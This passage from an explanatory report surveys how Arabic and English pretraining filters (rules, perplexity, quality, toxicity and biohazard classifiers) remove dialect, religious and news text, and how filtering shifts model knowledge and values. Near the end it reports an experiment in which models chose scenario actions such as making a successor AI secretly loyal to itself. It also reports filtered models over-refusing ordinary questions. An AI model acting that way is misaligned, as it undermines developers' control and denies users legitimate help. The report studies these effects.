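This takes people who can read the language well, and *FineWeb2* covers more than 1,000 languages, so its developers used statistics instead. For some rules, they calculated what share of English text the original limit removes, then chose the limit that removes the same share in the other language. For others, they chose a limit that removes exactly 10% of a reference collection. They trained 207 small models to compare such methods. They used a language's own Wikipedia, where one existed, as the reference for rules about word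 length, line endings and the share of words without letters.

These limits suit Arabic better than English ones would, but they suit encyclopedia articles best. One rule limits the share of lines that do not end in punctuation. Wikipedia articles consist largely of complete sentences, whereas lines of poetry and classical prose often have no closing punctuation. A threshold set for one language can therefore still be wrong for some kinds of writing in it. The Jais 3 developers avoided this by giving each source its own settings, but this requires knowing in advance what a source contains, and a general web crawl mixes sermons, dialect posts and shop pages.

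Another option is to clean a page instead of deleting it. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on an earlier family of Jais models, explains that the first Jais pipeline rejected documents over even a little noise. The revised pipeline rejects a document only if most of it is noise, and otherwise removes the bad sentences and words. It also converts symbols for religious expressions into ordinary text. Unicode, for instance, has a single character for the blessing that Muslims say after the Prophet's name. The report gives no removal rates, so readers cannot tell how much religious text the changes saved.

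The *Jais 2* developers also added hand-picked collections of religious texts, poetry and dialect. The dialect collection covers 17 varieties but has only about 600 million tokens, or 0.1% of the 624 billion Arabic tokens in the corpus. An addition this small is unlikely to make up for a filter that rejects a sizeable share of the dialect in the web pages.

*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* gives mixed evidence on whether strict rules produce better models. The developers trained the same small model four times, each time on 25 billion tokens from a different stage of filtering. The average score on ten Arabic benchmarks was 33.61% with raw text, 34.00% after the first half of the rules, 33.65% after all of them, and 34.03% after duplicates were also removed. When the developers later repeated a similar training run three times, the standard deviation was 0.35 points, so differences this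 small may be due to chance.

The average also hides larger changes in opposite directions. From the raw to the deduplicated version, the score on a benchmark of school exam questions fell from 31.56% to 28.11%, while the score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 54.20% to 59.03%.

*AQL-Lite* reports a similar test in which cleaning and rules raised the average by 0.65 points over raw text. Its developers caution against reading much into differences of less than about one point. The later steps added another 2.86 points, but the experiment does not separate the effects of dialect removal, quality scoring, safety scoring and deduplication. *FineWeb2* reports that its filters noticeably improved results in all nine languages tested, including Arabic. Filtering can clearly help, but benchmarks of this kind provide little evidence about whether a model has lost its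 knowledge of hadith or Moroccan dialect.

### Perplexity and the surprise of dialect

Simple rules cannot catch an advertisement written in neat paragraphs, so developers also score pages with trained models. One such score is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* words it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)]

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. In practice, the units may be pieces of words. Fluent text of a familiar kind has low perplexity, and random characters have very high perplexity.

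Abbas and colleagues scored documents with a simple language model that predicts each word from the few words before it. The model was trained on Arabic Wikipedia, which is written in MSA. They removed the 5% of documents with the highest perplexity in each dataset. In the last round of training they also removed documents with low perplexity, because the model being trained would learn little from text that is too predictable.

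A model trained on MSA assigns low probabilities to dialect words because they rarely appear in its training data. If it gives every word in a four-word MSA sentence a probability of one in 100, the sentence's perplexity is 100. If an Egyptian writes the same sentence with *ʿāyiz* for "I want", and the model gives that word a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to 1,000. The sentence is just as clear to an Egyptian reader, but its score is now closer to that of gibberish.

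Unfamiliar spelling has the same effect. Dialect has no single standard spelling, so one word may appear in several forms. Old poetry and religious prose might also score badly if their vocabulary is rare on Wikipedia. Their scores also depend on how the model treats rare words and whether the software removes vowel marks first.

How much dialect the 5% limit removes depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pages, of which 4,000 are in dialect, and those 4,000 have the highest perplexity. Removing the top 5% would delete every dialect page and 1,000 others. A dataset entirely in dialect would lose just 5% of its pages, because the filter would compare them with one another. Abbas and colleagues set a separate limit for each dataset, which gave some protection to collections that were mostly dialect, but not to dialect scattered through general web pages. They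 do not report how much dialect the filter removed, so the size of this effect in Fanar is unknown.

### Learning what "quality" means

An experiment in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* shows how much a quality classifier depends on its training examples. The developers trained three classifiers on different examples and tested them on 100 pages that people had labelled. The table covers 52 of these pages, half of them good. The page counts are calculated from the developers' published accuracy and F1 scores.

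| Examples of good text | Examples of bad text | Good pages recognised | Bad pages accepted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | Web text after cleaning | 2 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Wikipedia, news and a filtered web dataset | Raw web text | 9 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Wikipedia and FineWeb2 | Raw web text from a different extraction tool | 25 of 26 | 4 of 26 |

The first classifier had learned to separate Wikipedia from the rest of the web, so it rejected nearly every good page that did not look like Wikipedia. The third was trained with ordinary web pages among its good examples and identified almost all the good pages in the test. The test used so few pages that the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 2 and 25 is too large to dismiss. The test does not show how any of the classifiers treats dialect or religious writing, because the results do not report those categories separately.

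Accuracy alone would have hidden the first classifier's failure to recognize good pages. Half of the 100 labelled pages came from web text that still contained menus and other clutter, and the classifier was 94% accurate on those 50. The published scores imply that only three of them were good, and the classifier missed all three but correctly rejected the other 47.

Developers also use large language models to create the labels. A model scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and developers train a much smaller classifier to predict these scores so that they can score the whole corpus with less computation. The Fanar and Tahakom teams both used this method, which developers first applied to English, and discarded pages that scored 0 or 1.

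Abbas and colleagues had a language model score one million Arabic pages. The classifier trained on these scores was about 70% accurate, roughly the same as the English version. Pages that score 2 or higher stay in the corpus, so giving a page 4 instead of 3 does not affect whether it is kept. Only errors that move a page across the line between 1 and 2 do, so the 30% error rate does not show how many removals were mistakes. Abbas and colleagues do not say how common those errors were. Among the low-scoring pages, they found advertisements and adult content that earlier filters had missed.

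The classifier removed about 20% of the data. The team trained Fanar Star from scratch and switched to the filtered corpus only late in training, after two passes through the full one. The model had therefore already learned from the discarded pages, though it was trained on them fewer times than on the rest. A model trained only on the filtered corpus would not have learned from them at all.

The language of the instructions also affects the scores. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, the developers had a language model score 10,000 pages twice, once with an English prompt and once with an Arabic translation of it. The two sets of scores agreed on most pages, but the Arabic prompt tended to produce lower scores and more scores of 0 and 1. The same page could therefore pass under one prompt and fail under the other. The developers chose the English prompt because the model followed it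 better.

They then had the model score 100,000 pages and trained their classifier on those scores. The classifier's macro-F1 score was 0.48, close to the 0.50 reported for the English version. That is weak agreement with the language model's labels, although, as with Fanar, many disagreements would not affect whether a page is kept.

Despite this, the model trained on text filtered by the classifier scored highest in the team's tests, averaging 34.70%, up from 34.03% before the classifier was used. The final dataset had 136.9 billion words, compared with 170.6 billion with the best of the three quality classifiers. The developers acknowledge that filtering may discard a small amount of useful text, but argue that it removes much more noise and that the overall effect is "strongly positive".

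That conclusion holds for the benchmarks they used, many of which test school knowledge and reasoning, so pages that resemble lessons are likely to help. A condolence message, a folk song or an argument about bread prices may have little educational value but still show a model how people speak and what they care about. If the filter discarded such a page, its low score would be correct by the developer's definition, so measuring the classifier's accuracy would not reveal the loss. Neither team reports how its educational filter scored dialect or religious pages.

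The *AQL-Lite* developers trained a small language model on 100,000 labelled samples to score both quality, from 0 to 1, and several kinds of risk. They kept documents that scored at least 0.7 for quality. The typical error of the quality score was about 0.07, so a document that should score 0.75 could easily score below 0.7 and be discarded.

### Political text

None of these developers reports how much Arabic political text their filters removed. The closest figure is for one news source, 22.4% of which the *Jais 3* filter rejected because of acronyms, with no breakdown by subject. News includes a lot of politics, and political articles may have been more at risk than others because they probably use acronyms such as OPEC more often.

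Rules against repetition could also remove pages of protest chants, and a perplexity filter may score dialect badly, though people often use it to argue about politics. If supporters of one side write mainly in MSA and their opponents mainly in dialect, a filter that doesn't assess opinions could still remove more of one side's arguments. The published removal rates do not show whether this has happened.

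## Toxicity and safety filters in pretraining

Quality scores and rules about form can discard an Arabic sermon or protest chant whatever its subject, whereas toxicity and safety filters are meant to remove text because of its subject. Toxicity filters target material such as insults, hate speech and pornography. Safety filters target knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, such as how to make a virus more infectious.

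Nearly all published measurements of these filters come from English text. *AQL-Lite* has a safety filter for Arabic, but its developers don't report separately how much it removed. Any estimate of how much acceptable Arabic such filters remove therefore has to rely on how developers build them and how they behave on English text.

### From a definition of harm to a classifier

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) describe the toxicity filter they built to clean Common Corpus, a collection of out-of-copyright books and periodicals, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. They first tried an existing classifier trained on modern web text, but it did badly on this material. It tended to give high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

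They therefore built their own. They defined five kinds of harmful content: violence, and discrimination based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. Each passage gets a score from 0 to 3 for each kind. An objective mention of violence should score 0, and a call for violence should score 3.

People rated only 15 passages, and the researchers used these ratings to choose a language model to label the rest. Claude 3 Haiku often gave the maximum score when the people had not, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1 came closest to the human ratings, so the researchers had it label two million passages. They trained a smaller classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of them.

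Errors in classifying Arabic could enter at any point in this process. A loose definition of religious discrimination might cover a theologian's ordinary statement that unbelievers are mistaken. If people rate no Arabic passages, nobody will know how well the language model judges Arabic. Arnett and colleagues worked with nine languages, including Latin but not Arabic.

The results for violence are the most worrying for Arabic news. All the language models that Arnett and colleagues tested were very sensitive to any description of violence, even though the definition gives objective accounts a score of 0. Many such passages received only a 1, but a developer who discarded everything above 0 would lose them. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to score accounts of air strikes as mildly toxic, and reporting from Gaza, Syria or Sudan is full of such accounts.

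Arnett and colleagues added a content warning to passages their classifier flagged as mildly toxic and rewrote the worst passages in a "detoxified" form. This loses less information than deleting everything flagged, though a rewritten passage may no longer mean what its author meant.

### What harm filters remove from English text

Researchers have worried since at least 2021 that toxicity filters remove the speech of some groups along with the abuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites 2021 papers by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, and Dodge and colleagues' study of C4, for the concern that content filters are culturally biased.

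In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested newer tools for such a bias. They ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on pages from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of web text. Half the pages were in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and half were in the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text.

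This count does not show how much text the filters would remove, because Deas and colleagues compared average scores and did not apply a threshold. Suppose a filter removes pages with a toxicity score above 0.5. If pages in one variety average 0.04 and pages in another average 0.02, the first average is twice the second, but the filter may remove almost nothing from either variety.

The labels are also doubtful. The researchers chose the pages with a program trained on tweets, keeping those it scored as at least 80% likely to belong to a variety. Native speakers had checked the same program's choices in C4 and found features of African American Language in only 31% of pages scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those scored above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the RedPajama pages were similar, some filters may have scored them low because they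 were junk.

The native speakers also judged that 29% of the African American Language texts that passed C4's word-list filter were inappropriate for a language model to produce. Many of these texts contained a banned word in a different spelling or with some letters replaced by asterisks.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) directly measured what filters remove. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl and found every mention of a person who has a Wikipedia page. They grouped these people by gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans. Then they applied seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed.

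| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
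| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Most of the harm filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Pornography explains part of the gap, since "pornographic actor" was the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women. Origin had no consistent effect. Shutterstock's list removed mentions of post-colonial men less often than mentions of Western men, while the HateBase list removed them more often. Most Arabs in the sample were probably in the post-colonial groups, but Stranisci and Hardmeier do not report separate results for Arabs. They also did not check whether the removed sentences were acceptable, so the table shows removal rates, not error rates.

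The classifiers often disagreed about which sentences were harmful. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective only 459. Profanity-check flagged just 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Two developers who report removing toxic text may therefore have removed largely different text.

Quality filters were a poor substitute for harm filters. The one trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but only 9.5% of those the harm filters had flagged, so harmful sentences made up a slightly larger share of what remained.

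### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering could prevent a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The facts in the questions are fairly harmless in themselves, but a model that knows them is more likely to know dangerous ones too.

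O'Brien and colleagues began with a list of terms. They had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 of the 24,453 scientific papers that experts had already collected on these topics, and then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 entries, including "coronaviruses", "viral evolution" and "inactivated vaccine".

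The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining corpus, or about 34.5 million.

The weak version filtered the main corpus in the same way but added a classifier for the last phase of training, which used a smaller, more scientific collection. The classifier scored each flagged document and restored those with low scores to the training data. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

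The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The unfiltered model answered 53% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 40% for the strong filter and 41% for the weak one. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% without any knowledge of biology. On the questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%. When the researchers tested each answer separately instead of showing all four options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

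O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on the sensitive papers for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted learning the material. Protections that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, filtering did not help when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, because the models could read the answer there.

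The filters brought this benefit without a clear decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, although the strong filter lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests do not measure.

The word-list filter had a recall of 98% but a precision of 58% on a test set of mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. Its precision on ordinary web pages was probably much lower. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, and according to the published counts, only 8,538 (11%) contained the target knowledge. If those labels are right and the sample is typical, about 30 million of the documents removed from the main corpus did not contain that knowledge.

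O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk losing good documents rather than miss dangerous ones. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the final collection. If the scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would make sense only if missing a sensitive document were about 94 times as bad as losing an acceptable one.

A few randomly chosen documents that the classifier had rejected include an article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of Covid-19, a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied, and a news story about oil prices. The news story is in garbled English that reads like a machine translation, cites CNBC Arabic, and mentions the Omicron variant several times. Two documents from each source are too few to estimate an error rate, but none of these three would help anyone make a weapon.

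The main corpus is in English, and the list consists of English terms and scientific names. An Arabic page that spells "virus" as *fayrūs* would not match the list, so it would never reach the classifier. An Arabic medical article might still match, because writers often add scientific names in Latin letters. Two such names could be enough for the strong filter to remove an article about vaccination.

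The researchers suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which few documents contain, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A model can learn a tendency from many kinds of text, so removing the most obvious examples may not prevent this.

### Removing words instead of documents

According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found, as O'Brien and colleagues did, that removing whole documents can suppress a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi, who also works at Anthropic, and Radford, an independent researcher, tested whether a filter could remove only the sensitive words.

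The models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so the study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as a neighbouring subject that the model should still be taught. It tested two versions of the filter. In one, the model receives the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker also replaces those tokens in the model's input.

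Rathi and Radford first needed a label for every token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health". A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. A neighbouring token then counted too if it activated at least one, so that the method labelled a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", and not just its last word. They trained a small classifier on these labels so that they could process a whole corpus with little compute.

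The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained with the blank marker predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, with the filtered model matching an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Models trained with either method scored near chance on medical exam questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in most other subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores.

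The choice of filter also affected later training. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with the blank marker learned this distinction well, but the model trained with whole documents removed from its data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

A token filter is attractive for Arabic news because it could remove a militant's words and keep the journalist's, but its classifier would need to detect where the quotation ends. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on academic papers and educational web pages, mainly in English, and tested it only on educational web pages. It performed well there, with an F1 score of 0.89, but that result does not apply to Arabic, let alone to dialect.

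One study found that even a weak classifier trained on poor labels can suppress the target knowledge if the developer lowers the threshold for removal, accepts more wrong removals, and has enough computing power. This remedy could make matters worse if a developer applied it separately to each language, because the filter would wrongly remove the most text in the languages it classified least accurately.

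### Whether the filters catch text in other languages

A filter can also be too lenient with languages other than English. The clearest figures come from *Follow the Gradient*, in which Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) filtered fine-tuning data, the example conversations that developers use after pretraining. Training on harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's safeguards, so they judged each example by its effect on the model. They calculated how training on it would change the model's internal numbers, compared that change with the one produced by unsafe answers, and removed the 20% of examples with the most similar effects.

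One part of the data was WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The filter removed 18.7% of WildChat overall. It removed English conversations at 1.46 times that rate, or about 27%, and those in other major languages at 0.26 to 0.65 times that rate, or about 5% to 12%. In Aya, a multilingual collection, it removed English at 1.73 times the average rate. Reddy and colleagues give no separate figure for Arabic.

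They suggest that the other languages may have fared better because the dataset was already very clean. But the unsafe answers they used for comparison were in English, so the filter may partly have been detecting English. It could then have missed harmful examples in other languages, and removal rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a language model that scored each example for harmful content, which is closer to how pretraining filters work. With the same 20% limit, this model removed 19.2% of Aya, where only about 7% of the examples are in English, while the filter based on training effects removed 11.7%. The leniency towards other languages may therefore be specific to filtering by training effects.

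In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) give a reason a filter tuned on one language may not suit another. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and some filters judge an example by activity in a single layer. Li and colleagues asked four models harmful questions in 18 languages, including Arabic. They strengthened and weakened each layer in turn and counted how often the model still gave a safe answer.

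The most important layers only partly overlapped across languages. In Qwen3-8B, layer 19 mattered most across all languages combined. Apart from layer 19, the most important layers were 14 and 13 for English and 27 and 17 for Arabic. A filter that combined the shared layer with each language's own layers beat the best single-layer filter on three of the four models and roughly matched it on the fourth.

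The examples that this filter ranked as most risky often described fictional disasters, crimes or violence, or contained a sensitive word in a harmless sentence, and not all of them were harmful to read. Removing them may still have been right for the filter's purpose, because models trained on the highest-ranked examples gave more harmful answers. But the developer would also lose ordinary stories. Li and colleagues warn that their method may be biased in languages with little data.

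Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from the small amount of it in its English training documents. If a model can learn from so little text, a safety filter that works only in English might leave enough hazardous Arabic text for the model to learn the facts it removed in English. None of these studies tested this.

The table shows which languages each study covered and what its figures reveal about errors.

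| Study | Languages | Figures that bear on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Arnett and colleagues | Nine, without Arabic | Toxicity scores for each collection |
| Deas and colleagues | English | Average scores for two varieties |
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | English | Removed mentions by gender and origin |
| O'Brien and colleagues | English | Overall precision and recall, and a few removed documents |
| Rathi and Radford | Mainly English | Overall accuracy, and the model's scores in other subjects |
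| Reddy and colleagues | Many | Removal rates for English and other major languages |
| Li and colleagues | 18 in the main analysis, with Arabic | Harmful answers by language after training |

None of these figures is a false positive rate for Arabic. Developers of commercial models publish even less. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones describe their harm filters only in general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, briefly mentions filters for sexual content and personal data, and plans for filters aimed at individual harms, but gives no error rates.

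### An Arabic news report in the pipeline

Suppose an Arabic news site reports a bombing. The report gives the number of dead, quotes two sentences from the armed group that claimed the attack, and ends with the government's condemnation. The quotation calls the bomber *shahīd* and threatens further attacks. A developer who wants to keep extremist material out of a model could lose the report at any of these steps:

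1. The developer removes every page from a list of banned websites. The report disappears if the site is on the list, perhaps because it also publishes the group's statements in full.

2. The software searches the remaining pages for banned terms. If the list includes Arabic, the group's name and the word for "explosives" could supply the two matches that O'Brien and colleagues required. With their strong filter, the report would go no further.

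3. A classifier scores the flagged pages. If it learned from a language model that treats every account of violence as harmful, it may give the report a high score even without the quotation.

4. A token filter checks whatever is left. It might hide only the quotation, which is what the developer wants. It might also hide the words around it, including "the group claimed", and leave a sentence that no longer shows who was speaking.

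5. After pretraining, the developer turns some news reports into questions and answers for fine-tuning. Another filter may reject the example based on this report because it resembles unsafe answers about bombs.

Longer documents are at greater risk at the third step. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used can process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so their software splits longer documents into parts and removes the whole document if any part scores too high. A short report fits into one part, and the condemnation at the end may lower its score. A live blog covering a full day of the war might fill ten parts. If each part had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, the blog would have an 18% chance of being removed.

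Several small error rates can also add up. Suppose that each of the five steps, used alone, would reject 5% of acceptable reports like this one, so a developer who checked only one step would see a 5% loss. The total loss would be 5% if all five steps rejected the same reports and 25% if each rejected different ones. It would probably lie in between, because the steps react to some of the same words but not in the same way.

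If the developer had built the filters only for English, the Arabic report would probably pass the list of terms, but so would the armed group's full statement in Arabic. The same filters could still remove an accurate English translation of the report.

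## How removed text can change what a model knows and values

If a filter wrongly discards one accurate report of a bombing, the model will hardly change, because it learns from millions of other documents. The loss could matter if the filter discards most reports of that kind. For such errors to change a finished model, four things have to be true:

1. The filter removes some kinds of acceptable text much more often than others.
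2. The model therefore trains on too little of that text, or on a different mix of texts.
3. This changes what the model knows, or what it associates with a word or a group of people.
4. Later training does not repair the change.

Researchers have measured uneven removal in Arabic. For instance, the default settings of the *Jais 3* filter would have removed 38% of Arabic Wikipedia but 12% of a corpus of dialect conversations. Most of the evidence for the other three points comes from English and Chinese.

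Changes in a model's values are harder to test for than gaps in its knowledge. A model's values are its tendencies to judge or choose in certain ways. For example, it may treat a mother who calls her dead son *shahīd* as grieving or as praising terrorism.

### How a filter changes the mix

The figures in this example are invented. A corpus contains 1,000 documents that use the word *shaheed*, and a developer applies a filter meant to remove text that glorifies terrorism.

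| Kind of document | Before | Removal rate | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Devotional | 700 | 10% | 630 | 70% | 88.7% |
| News | 200 | 70% | 60 | 20% | 8.5% |
| Glorifying | 100 | 80% | 20 | 10% | 2.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 29% | 710 | 100% | 100% |

Of the 290 documents the filter removes, 210 are acceptable. News falls from 20% of the documents to 8.5%, so the model would learn the word mainly from prayers and sermons and only a little from news reporting. The developer might still count the filter as a success because it catches 80% of the glorifying documents.

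The same calculation works for any kind of text:

share after = share before × (1 − removal rate for that kind) / (1 − overall removal rate)

For news, this is 0.20 × 0.30 / 0.71, or 0.085. If the filter removed 29% of every kind of document, the model would have less text to learn from, but the mix would stay the same.

Changing the mix of documents also changes the model's predictions. Suppose news reports follow *shaheed* with the place or date of a death half the time, devotional texts 2% of the time and glorifying texts 10% of the time. A model that matched the original documents perfectly would assign a 12.4% probability to a place or date coming next. After filtering, that probability would be 6.3%.

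The shift also depends on the prompt. If the prompt begins with the name of a news agency, which marks the text as news, the model may still predict a place or date about half the time, as long as 60 reports were enough to learn the pattern. The shift would appear mainly when the prompt leaves the meaning open, as when a user asks what sort of person people call *shaheed*.

It is unclear which way the model's attitudes would move. Filtering leaves one glorifying document for every three news reports, down from one for every two. The model might therefore associate the word less with militancy and more with prayer, but learn little about the civilians reporters use it to describe.

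The 60 surviving reports would probably not be typical either. A filter that reacts to violence and the names of armed groups is more likely to keep a story about a firefighter who died at work than one about a family killed in an air strike.

### Experiments with filtered and unfiltered text

O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filter can keep a model from learning narrow facts about biology. Other experiments have tested whether filtering also changes broader abilities and tendencies.

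In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two English corpora, C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a toxicity classifier.

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. On every test, the model that recognised toxicity best was trained with the opposite filter, which removed the documents that were least toxic. A company that uses a model trained on text filtered for toxicity to moderate posts or filter the next corpus may therefore get less accurate results.

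Toxicity filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. Removing the most toxic 14% of C4 lowered the average question-answering score by 1.2%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have done worse partly because they had less text. But a quality filter that removed 54% of C4 raised the average by 0.7%, so the kind of text removed must also matter.

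Some changes were unintended. Removing low-quality text made the models produce more toxic text. Leaving Wikipedia out of the Pile raised toxic output by about 4%, although Wikipedia makes up only 2% of that corpus. The researchers trained only one model for each mix of sources, so chance may explain some of this difference.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained two models for each proportion.

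The models trained with some 4chan text were more toxic at first but easier to make less toxic afterwards. The table compares average toxicity scores, out of 100, for a model trained only on C4 and a model trained with 10% toxic text. Steering means shifting a model's internal activity, as it generates text, away from the pattern that represents toxicity. Preference training means training a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

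| Method of reducing toxicity | C4 only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained with 4chan posts. Weak steering did little harm to either. The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, which sometimes labels neutral text as toxic, so they are only a rough measure of abuse.

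Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. It has more concepts than separate directions, so some of them overlap. The researchers measure how entangled concept *i* is by its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

entanglement of *i* = largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the two directions as vectors of length 1. The result is 0 if concept *i* overlaps with nothing and 1 if it shares a direction with another concept. In a toy model, a pattern rare in the training data was highly entangled, and adding examples of it sharply reduced the overlap.

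If the same is true of *shaheed*, a model that has seen few news reports with the word may not clearly separate reporting a death from praising the dead person. Training it later to avoid praising terrorists could also make it avoid news that uses the word. Rathi and Radford saw something similar in English, where models trained without medical documents refused too many ordinary questions. Nobody has tested whether this happens with an Arabic word.

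The experiment that comes closest to measuring values concerns text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of mostly English web text. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, about 9% of the data, and repeated other documents to keep the amount of text the same. For two other models, they kept everything and added about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

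They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

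| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about one subject therefore changed which actions a model preferred. But that text described the role the researchers asked the model to play. Text about Palestinians or Muslims describes other people, so it may affect a model's choices less, or differently. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model for each row, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world.

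Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen almost no AI in that situation. A sermon that quotes militants to refute them has the same structure, and the quotation could easily trigger a toxicity filter. If models learn about people the way they learned about AI here, filtering out such sermons could do more harm than filtering out the same number of ordinary ones.

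### Training text shaped by governments

Censorship has removed text on a scale that few researchers could reproduce. China blocks Chinese-language Wikipedia, and many people there use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia with about 16 times as many entries. Baidu Baike's staff review every edit before it appears. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared what software learns from each encyclopedia.

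They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the lists show which words a corpus associates with one another. For words such as "election", Yang and Roberts calculated:

association = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

In one comparison the positive words meant stability and prosperity, and the negative ones meant chaos and decline. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more positive the associations were in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

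| Subject | Difference |
|---|---:|
| Protest and other collective action | −0.66 |
| Freedom | −0.62 |
| Democracy | −0.50 |
| Elections | −0.27 |
| Figures praised by the Communist Party | +0.59 |
| The Communist Party | +1.05 |

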